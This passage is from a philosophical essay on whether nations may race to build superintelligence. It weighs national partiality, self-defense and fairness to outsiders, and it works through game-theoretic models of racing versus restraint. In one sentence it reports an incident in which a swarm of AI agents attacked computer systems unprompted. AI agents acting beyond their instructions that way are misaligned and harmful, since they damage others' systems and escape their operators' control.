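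In 1945 physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, although their written report called for further work. The test went ahead. We now know that ignition was impossible, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know it then. They at least had a calculation, whereas no one has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new AI model. Häggström thinks developers are responsible for showing, before release, that the risk is small.

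Showing that a risk is small may not be enough to justify imposing it on outsiders. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer discusses, defends air travel on the conditions that airlines take due care and that anyone injured by falling debris can claim compensation. A country that gives up safety for speed almost by definition has trouble meeting the first condition. It could meet the second after a limited accident, such as a failed power grid abroad, and in such cases governments owe foreigners more than they owe their own citizens. Goodin notes that American law limited the liability of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million. If a reactor near Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognized that limit for damages owed to Canadians. No country could meet the second condition after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive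 compensation.

### Self-defense with bystanders

The most serious reply appeals to self-defense, which most people accept can sometimes justify endangering the innocent. In a case from Hurka that Davis retells, a father can stop his daughter's attacker only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, even if it kills more than one bystander, provided he isn't aiming at them. He adds that a nation at war may likewise give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians it kills as a side effect. David Lefkowitz objects that a person may not throw the same grenade to save a mere compatriot if it will kill a foreigner. Davis answers that nationality counts in war but not in this everyday case, though he leaves open how much it counts in war.

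Even if Hurka is right, the father's excuse depends on an attack that is really happening, on having no safer way to stop it, and on some limit to the number of bystanders. A race against a rival who might have agreed to stop fails the second condition. AI might also kill the citizens it is meant to protect, and a grenade that might kill the daughter along with everyone else in town would be hard to defend as a way of protecting her.

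An American could instead argue that if restraint would leave Americans at China's mercy, they don't have to accept that danger to protect Brazilians. The philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that morality doesn't require people to give up their lives, or put them at significant risk, for the sake of others, and *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* extends this permission to nations. But Quong is defending people who harm someone who threatens them, even if that person is innocent, like a man who has been pushed off a roof and will crush someone below. Brazilians pose no such threat to Americans. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* adds that attacking to prevent a threat usually fails the requirement of necessity, and a race begun on suspicion has the same weakness. The argument works best for a country that has sought joint restraint, been refused, and can show that racing is more likely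 to protect its people than to kill them.

### What outsiders may do for themselves

Brazilians, Kenyans and Germans may also favor their own countries, within McMahan's limits, which leave them the most freedom in deciding whom to benefit. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it would ordinarily wrong nobody by refusing to sell those machines to a country that was racing. Bombing a data center would kill the people working there, so it would need the same self-defense justification that the racers need.

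Supporters of a coalition of middle powers, influential countries without a leading AI program, have proposed using such measures in order of severity. Members would start with export controls, then move to sanctions and economic isolation if a country kept pursuing superintelligence. In extreme cases they would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The trade measures are easy to defend as long as they don't deprive ordinary people of food or medicine. The last step has the same weakness as any preventive attack, and outsiders who took it on thin evidence would themselves be risking other people's lives.

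Building rival systems is a poor alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that private AI investment in the United States came to nearly $286 billion in 2025, and that no coalition of middle powers could match that. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises them not to try. It suggests that they keep enough economic and military strength to bargain with, and demand a pause or slowdown if the United States seems on its way to total dominance, though the United States may refuse. A third competitor would also impose on everyone else the same risk it had objected to.

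Outsiders can also appeal to law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's principle for dealing with potential catastrophes, and concludes that the danger from AI would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence. Outsiders can use this argument against a government that demands proof of disaster before accepting limits, but it doesn't give Brazil a way to enforce those limits.

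The outsiders' best protection may be an agreement they have little part in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the coalition by unanimous consent. A Brazilian could fairly object to having no seat. But by Scanlon's test, this objection is much weaker than the complaint against the AI race, because having no seat is a far smaller burden than a real chance of being killed.

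## The view that the two nations are not in the same position

Hare's rule only requires people to treat like cases alike, so Americans could claim a permission that they denied to the Chinese if the two countries were not in relevantly similar positions. A Brazilian who wanted neither country to race might still care a great deal which of them won, and if she had good reason to prefer an American victory, their positions would differ in a relevant way. Americans who want their country to lead usually point to its form of government. They can also point out that it is ahead, or say that China started the race.

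### Democracies and dictatorships

Aschenbrenner made the case about government in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that past dictatorships never lasted forever because rulers had to fear coups and rebellions. A ruler with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could have an army and police force of perfectly obedient robots, and might never lose power. He says his worry isn't just that "our values are better". He believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants institutions that let people experiment and correct their mistakes.

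The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was blunter in a 2023 essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote. He called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk of the technology, and said China's leaders view AI as a means of "authoritarian population control, full stop." Fortune (2023) reported that he predicted they would give the same tools to other authoritarian rulers. It also quoted him as saying that policy conversations about AI change completely once the subject is China, and that people suddenly say American technology companies need to succeed.

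In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats have always been limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because most people are only willing to be so inhumane. He argues that AI would remove this limit. He wants democracies to have the AI tools to defeat autocracies, but would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

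Amodei's policy proposals have changed more than his opinion of the Chinese government. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted AI companies to slow down and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He has held much the same view of China while proposing quite different policies, so that view alone can't determine how fast the United States should develop AI.

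### What the appeal to government commits people to

Amodei says he singles out China because it is the country that most combines skill in AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, not out of animus. By Hare's standard this is a universal reason, since it would apply to the United States if Americans lost their democracy. Amodei partly accepts this. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might seize power with AI, but he lists democracies with strong AI industries next and also includes AI companies. He adds that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

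However, this is no longer a reason for Americans to favor Americans. The principle behind it is something like this:

- For every person *p*: if an act will help the better-governed country lead in AI, *p* has a reason to do it.

An engineer in Shanghai would have the same aim under this principle as an engineer in California. Amodei comes close to saying so, since he thinks the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's use of AI and have no say in their government's actions. If he is right about the two governments, the engineer in Shanghai should hope that her own government doesn't develop powerful AI first.

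A shared aim can't be self-defeating in the way that Parfit's separate aims are, and it might even support a duty to seek the lead. But people who appeal to a shared aim can no longer count an American death as worse than a Chinese or Brazilian one, so a dangerous race becomes harder to justify.

Suppose, for illustration, that a future in which the United States leads is worth 100, one in which China leads is worth 20, and a catastrophe that destroys both countries is worth 0. Suppose also that racing raises the American chance of winning from 60% to 80%. Leaving out the danger of catastrophe, racing has an expected value of 84 and restraint 68. An impartial judge could then accept up to about a 19% chance that racing destroys both countries. If a future led by China is worth 60 instead of 20, that limit falls to about 9%. So the judge needs to know not only that democracy is better than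 dictatorship, but also how much better, how far racing would change the odds of winning, and how much danger it would add.

Aschenbrenner is confident about the stakes, but he says he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He thinks the record of such dictatorships makes it too risky to rely on that.

The comparison also has to cover how each government would behave once nobody could resist it, and present conduct is an imperfect guide to that. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it. Amodei points out that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government might get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army on its own citizens. A president who has to win elections and obey courts is probably still the safer choice, but by less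 than a comparison of the two countries today would suggest.

There is also a chance that neither government would be in control. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard, an American writer on education, objects that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey whichever state builds them. If the winner loses control of its AI, it hardly matters how good its constitution was. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan for a coalition of democracies to win the race is flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and against American security interests. If Tegmark is right, even someone who strongly prefers democracy should oppose the race.

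### When both sides think they have the better government

A Chinese official can accept the principle that the better-governed country may lead in AI, and apply it to China. In *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a 2024 report for the Washington think tank Third Way, Shen and Kessler mostly argue that American values are an advantage, but some of their figures would support the official's case. A 2022 survey found that 91% of Chinese citizens trusted their government, against 37% of Americans. China's poverty rate fell from nearly 90% in 1981 to under 4% in 2016. The official could conclude that a trusted government with this record ought to have the most powerful technology. Weber, a German, and Durkheim, a Frenchman, were in the same position during the First World War.

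A rule that the better-governed country may race permits at most one country to race. But governments act on what they believe, so if each believes it is the better governed, both will race. At least one of them must be mistaken, and the mistake harms both, since each gets 2 in the two-player game, just as if both had simply favored themselves.

Philosophers have used everyday examples to study whether the two sides should become less confident when they learn that they disagree. In one from David Christensen, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. I work out in my head that we each owe $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Until we check, I should be much less sure of my answer. But I needn't be if my friend has been drinking, or if she gets $450, which is more than the whole bill. I do need a reason of this kind, and I can't decide that she must be bad at arithmetic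 just because she didn't get $43.

An American who dismissed the Chinese official's view merely because it was pro-Chinese would be cheating in the same way. But there is an independent reason to distrust the official, who could lose a career or worse by reaching the opposite conclusion. The Americans in this debate face milder pressures. Amodei runs an AI company and Andreessen invests in technology companies. Aschenbrenner manages a hedge fund that grew from just over $100 million in late 2024 to more than $4 billion by early 2026, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone else check them.

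Xue and Guo (2024), in *AI Cold War with China?*, think the United States has an advantage because its companies, academics and activists argue publicly about the ethics of AI, while in China the government issues mandates from the center. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different conceptions of justice still agree on certain steps. Open argument makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't guarantee a right answer. That is a reason to give more weight to conclusions that have survived it, without assuming that American values are correct.

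The strength of the evidence for treating the two nations differently depends on what the two sides disagree about. There is strong evidence about how the Chinese government would use AI against its own people. Aschenbrenner cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, which people of any nationality can recognize as evidence of this. The survey about trust is weak evidence on the other side, because people who live under censorship can't easily compare governments or safely criticize their own. It is less clear how each country would treat foreigners if it could dictate to them, and a Chinese critic would certainly bring up the invasion of Iraq.

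The evidence is thinnest on safety, which matters most to outsiders. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI "that US companies are carefully preventing". But in the same essay he described an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. An American can therefore be nearly certain that China's government is worse for Chinese dissidents and still have little idea which country would race more safely.

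Even a true claim about the rival's government can make restraint harder to arrange. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser complained that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after he had called it a "grave danger". The writer cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but admits that the study did not cover the leaders who negotiate. Morgenthau saw no conflict between condemning a government and bargaining with it.

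### Who is ahead

The United States is ahead in building AI models, whatever people think of its government. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Aschenbrenner's plan to give up some of the lead for safety called for a lead of perhaps two years. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

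It is hard to use this difference in position to justify permission for only one country. The principle that the country ahead may race applies to every country, so it would permit China to race as soon as a Chinese company overtook the Americans, and no American who now relies on the principle would accept that. It is also not obvious why being ahead should entitle a country to race.

If anything, being ahead is a reason to hold back. A cyclist who is six minutes ahead can stop for five minutes to fix a brake and still lead, while the cyclist behind falls further back by stopping. The leading country may likewise lose less by holding back, and the follower may be more tempted to race, although how much depends on the payoffs. If so, the two countries have different duties. The leader should be more willing to pause first, and the follower should not use that pause to overtake it.

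The forecaster Eli Lifland argues for something like this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (December 2026). Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States should resume research only if negotiation fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland values the American lead mainly because it makes this offer possible. In Lifland's view, the lead is far too short to solve the problem alone, since making superintelligence safe would probably take many years of slower progress.

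The leader also has to offer terms the follower could accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. Such a deal would also fail Hobbes's test for fair terms. An agreement that froze both countries where they stood would formally restrain them equally, but it would make the American lead permanent.

These duties are clear only if the two countries agree on who is ahead, and they may not. Bauschard points out that one country can have the best models while the other has stronger robotics or uses AI in more factories. Each government could then honestly call itself the follower in whatever field worried it most, and wait for the other to go first. A very large lead creates a different danger. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if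 Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, which is when China would have the most reason to act desperately.

### Who began the race

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that alarmed Washington. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In this comparison, China made a threatening move and the United States had to respond.

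The dates don't fit this view very well, because each side can usually find an earlier event to blame on the other. Aschenbrenner had written the year before that American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had, and that the Chinese leadership had yet to "wake up" to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a US government commission advised Congress in 2024 to fund a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A Chinese official could cite both as proof that the Americans started the race. An American could answer by citing China's 2017 national plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

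Who started matters in Alex's case because he wronged Vincent by trespassing on his land. It doesn't matter with AI, because the companies that started building large models were mostly trying to make a better product, and a baker who opens the first shop on a street hasn't attacked whoever opens the next one. Some later acts, such as stealing a rival's models, were more like trespass. A victim may secure its models against further theft, but that doesn't permit it to rush out the next one before anyone has tested it.

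Even if a country could prove that the other started the race, it would have no excuse for refusing a fair offer to stop. People who start a quarrel are often expected to make the first move toward ending it, and the same could reasonably be asked of the country that started this race. If the United States started it, Americans have one more reason to make the first offer.

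## Whether the AI race is a trap for both sides

A fair offer to stop is worth making only if both countries would rather stop together than race together, and the agreement will last only if neither gains much by breaking it. Parfit's argument against partiality applies only when both would rather stop together but at least one would gain a lot by breaking the agreement. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when this happens, based on how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gains. Their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a country that holds back.

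Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, competing teams give up safety for speed, and they give up more when they are hostile to each other or know too much about each other's progress. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that the harm from a catastrophe in that model never exceeds the value of winning. Later models drop this limit, which matters a great deal.

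### How a shared danger changes the game

The RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries using only four quantities. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. Each has an even chance of being first if they move at the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

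A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one in four, which makes the gain 2. Each country can then expect:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
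| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

In both columns, the countries do better if they both hold back than if they both race. A country gains by racing against a rival that holds back only in the first column. In the second, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In general, this threshold is the gain from racing divided by the shared cost, *c*, so it would fall to one in ten if *c* were 20.

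However large *c* is, racing remains the best response to a rival that races. This follows from the assumption that one racing country exposes both to the full danger, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without becoming safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. If it added enough, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

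### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The shared cost *c* combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. To separate them, suppose that winning the race safely is worth *W* to a country, a catastrophe is worth *D*, a negative number, and the status quo, in which nobody builds superintelligence, is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds it loses control. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|. When *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), this value is negative and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

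If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, a joint halt is preferable to an unopposed American race only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. People who think human extinction would be far worse than an American victory would be good can therefore prefer a joint halt even if they think extinction is unlikely.

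This formula doesn't include the value of losing, because neither country loses if neither races. The fear of a terrible defeat by China is therefore not a reason to break an agreement that China is keeping. But that fear does raise how confident the United States must be that China will hold back before it holds back itself. If there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, the United States would need to put the chance of Chinese restraint above 44%. If losing were three times as bad, the threshold would be 62%.

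At the other extreme, suppose losing does a country no harm, and a catastrophe is still nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 5%, both countries prefer racing together to holding back together, because each has an even chance of winning and catastrophe is unlikely. Between 5% and 10% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in an assurance game. In this example, the trap that Parfit describes exists only in a rather narrow range, where the risk makes racing together worse for both countries than holding back together, but each would still expect to gain by racing alone.

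### The case for an assurance game

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they count against racing.

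If China believed an American AI project would end its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, it would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. If the project survived, the Americans would have a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, which would threaten them too if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have much the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, which would endanger the democracy the race was meant to protect.

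Katzke and Futerman therefore rank mutual restraint far above every other outcome. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. If these numbers are taken literally, restraint has the higher expected payoff for a country that sees even a one-in-eight chance that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

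In one example, a government races despite the risk. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading to either Chinese domination or a loss of control. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would wait if it thought the chance of China building was only 5%. A country that fears a race can therefore start one, and a credible Chinese promise not to build could persuade the United States to wait.

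Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma already described into an assurance game by changing three payoffs. First, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time for laws, treaties and safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, for instance, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the risks of AI and of war.

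| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing together is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| A lead is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation also brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1 in 3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 1 in 9 |

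The first change makes the trap worse but doesn't remove it, since both countries lose more if they both race and each still gains by racing alone. After the second, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the third produces an assurance game, and it depends on the benefits of successful cooperation. A skeptic can therefore accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of racing and still doubt that two hostile governments would get a payoff of 5 from an agreement.

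A skeptic might also doubt that governments want only to survive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security on this measure, and the paper concludes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But if ψ is 1 and both countries add ten units of capability, neither country's security changes. If ψ is less than 1, both are better off. Both countries therefore lose by racing together only if ψ is greater than 1 or they care about something the formula omits, such as safety. Governments that cared only about rank would not be trapped, judged by their own standards, as Gruzalski's point about comparative goods implies.

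### When one country is ahead

The models so far treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead and call the two the Frontrunner and the Laggard. Each either races or pauses, and five quantities determine how well it does:

- Δ is the capability gap between them, which is 0 when they are level.
- σ is technological uncertainty, which in practice sets how much the outcome depends on luck instead of the gap.
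- *W* is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so it gets nothing when *W* is 1.
- *s* is the safety level, the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a country that paused and 0.85 for one that raced.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, which both countries pay. A safe win is worth 1.

The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. When both countries make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ. If σ is 0.2, *B* is 0.75, and an equally matched country raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 68% by racing while its rival pauses.

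Let *P* be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* > *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival when

*C* > *sW*(1 − *P*)(*e*^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For equally matched countries with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, these thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. The expected payoffs at three costs show what changes:

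| | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1.5 | *C* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race alone | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Pause alone | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. In the third, each country does best by pausing, whether its rival races or pauses. That never happens in the RAND model, where a country racing alone always creates the full danger. In this model, a country that pauses alone still wins about a third of the time, and when it does, it keeps control of its system and both countries are safe.

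Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both sides race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. In Trust, there are two stable outcomes: both race or both pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races.

Subversion requires one side to be ahead. Suppose the Frontrunner would win three times in four if both sides made the same choice, and the other numbers stay the same. Below a cost of about 0.58, both race, although the Frontrunner would prefer to pause if the Laggard did. Between about 0.58 and 1.64, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races. Above 1.64, both pause. By these formulas, the Trust world disappears once the Frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 64%. A leader gains little from recklessness because it will probably win anyway, whereas the follower may see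 no other way to catch up. This supports the view that the leader should be more willing to pause first, but it also means that the leader's example may not be enough to make the follower pause.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. Between equally matched countries, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.23 and 1.22. Halving σ raises them to about 1.59 and 8.86, because a small burst of speed then settles the race more reliably. The model also assumes that somebody always wins, even if both countries pause, which matters for a moratorium. Pausing here means developing superintelligence carefully, and if *W* is 1, each of two equally matched countries still has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. An agreement under which nobody built superintelligence, or both countries shared it, could be worth more to each of them than such a pause.

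### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

It seems obvious that a larger disaster should make countries more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not, once a race is under way. One country deploys AGI first, at a cost of *I*. With probability π the system is safe and brings its owner *V*. Otherwise both countries suffer a disaster of size *D*. If the second country gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

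- for the first to deploy, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the other country, −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. Suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 3, *I* is 1 and *D* is 10. The first country can expect −0.6 and the second −2, so each wants to go first despite expecting a loss. If *D* rises to 100, the payoffs are −18.6 and −20, and going first is still better by 1.4. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

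The algebra is correct, but it compares only deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than either of those outcomes. Tan deliberately leaves this outcome out because he takes the rival's acceleration as given, and he contrasts his model with RAND's, in which countries choose before the race begins. Abraham and colleagues also find that racing is the best response to a rival that races, but the two models differ on whether a government should assume that its rival cannot be stopped. Tan's proof can't settle that question because it starts from that assumption.

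Tan's model also shows how fear of catastrophe can speed up a race. Suppose each government thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With *D* at 100, that 10-point gap adds 10 to the value each sees in going first, because each believes it would be protecting everyone, though at least one of them is wrong. This added reason to race doesn't depend on national partiality, since a government that cared equally about Americans and Chinese would reason the same way.

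One of his remedies is to share the prize. If the second country were certain to get half, neither would gain anything by going first.

### When rivals can watch each other

Real governments can change course when they see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues add this possibility by dividing the race into rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Both start at the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

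This example uses the earlier numbers with a shared cost of 1, which produced a prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that ordinary AI is worth 1 per round to each country while both hold back and 0.5 while both race, and that a country racing alone gets 1.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 10.6. If the chance is 90%, keeping it is worth about 6.1 and breaking it about 7.0. The threat of a future race therefore deters cheating when AGI is some way off, but not when it is close. The threat also depends on each country noticing when the other cheats.

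In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can choose any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. When the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Instead of racing, the companies can keep level with safety research, which the paper calls *pacing*. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves, and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's AI improves.

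Whether the companies race or pace themselves depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they can't sustain pacing, and both do better by racing together. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can be stable, as in an assurance game. At higher levels, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one-half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research can make restraint easier to sustain.

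This model contains no lasting prisoner's dilemma as long as the companies start level with each other and with safety and can see each other's progress. Whenever both would prefer to pace, they can, because each knows that cheating would set off a race. But companies often keep their best models private, and a company whose progress stays hidden for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. If the delay is longer, neither company would keep to pacing even though both would prefer it. In that case secrecy creates the trap, and inspectors could remove it by shortening the delay, without changing what either side wants.

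A company that starts ahead has a harder choice, because slowing down lets its rival catch up. The leader slows down if safety is close behind, and both companies then advance only as fast as safety does, but it keeps racing if safety is too far behind.

### What the models leave out

Apart from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, these models have only two players, and most treat a government as having a single set of interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also has an election to win, which may make it care more about the next two years than the next twenty. A leader might also want things from superintelligence that most citizens would not risk their lives for, such as a place in history or a much longer life. The payoffs that drive a race can therefore differ from the payoffs to the people a government claims to be racing for.

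In these models, both governments usually see the same risks. Abraham and colleagues list this as one of their simplifications, along with the assumption that being first is an advantage. A country that came second might learn from the leader's mistakes, or gain more by using AI widely than by inventing it. Small accidents could also cause a public backlash that slowed a reckless country down, so rushing would not help it win. The models also leave out any concern for the rival's people, which would change the payoffs.

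None of the thresholds is a measurement. Nobody knows whether the real *C* is 0.5 or 50, and the two governments may never have asked themselves. The models do show which facts matter, and that a government can't conclude it is in a prisoner's dilemma just because it would hate to lose.

### What each game means for the permission

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, Parfit's argument applies, and trust alone won't get the two sides out of it. An American who claims permission to race in that case must either accept an exception to that permission or explain why it doesn't matter that the principle fails the people it is supposed to serve.

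Partiality is less of a problem if the AI race is an assurance game. An American government that cares only about Americans then has reason to hold back once it is confident enough that China will too. If both governments race out of mistrust, each has still made the best choice available, so partiality can lead to a bad outcome but doesn't have to. In Parfit's terms, partiality here is indeterminate rather than self-defeating. A nationalist doesn't need to revise the permission to favor their own country, but has a strong reason, on purely national grounds, to support inspections and other ways of building trust.

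If *C* is high enough to make restraint best whatever the rival does, partiality does not support racing. A government that raced would endanger its own people for nothing, and China's racing would not excuse it.

The argument from shared failure also does not apply to a race that both sides prefer to restraint, as at the lowest levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Neither side loses by its own standard, so neither can complain that partiality has failed it. The objection would have to come from outsiders, who share the danger and may get little of the prize. The argument does not apply to Subversion either. With *C* at 1 in the earlier example, the Laggard gets 0.29 by racing while the Frontrunner pauses, compared with 0.25 if both paused. The Frontrunner gets 0.52 instead of 0.75. The Frontrunner may well think this unfair, but the failure is not shared, because the Laggard has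 gained.

Governments can also be wrong about which game they are in. Suppose *C* is really 3.5 and both governments believe it is 0.5. Both race, and both do worse than if they had paused, but the cause is their mistake about *C*, not their partiality. Parfit counts a principle as directly self-defeating only when people follow it successfully, and these governments have failed to do what was best for their own citizens. An official who cares about those citizens has strong reason to seek better information about the danger before deciding to race.

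## How much self-preference it takes to create the trap

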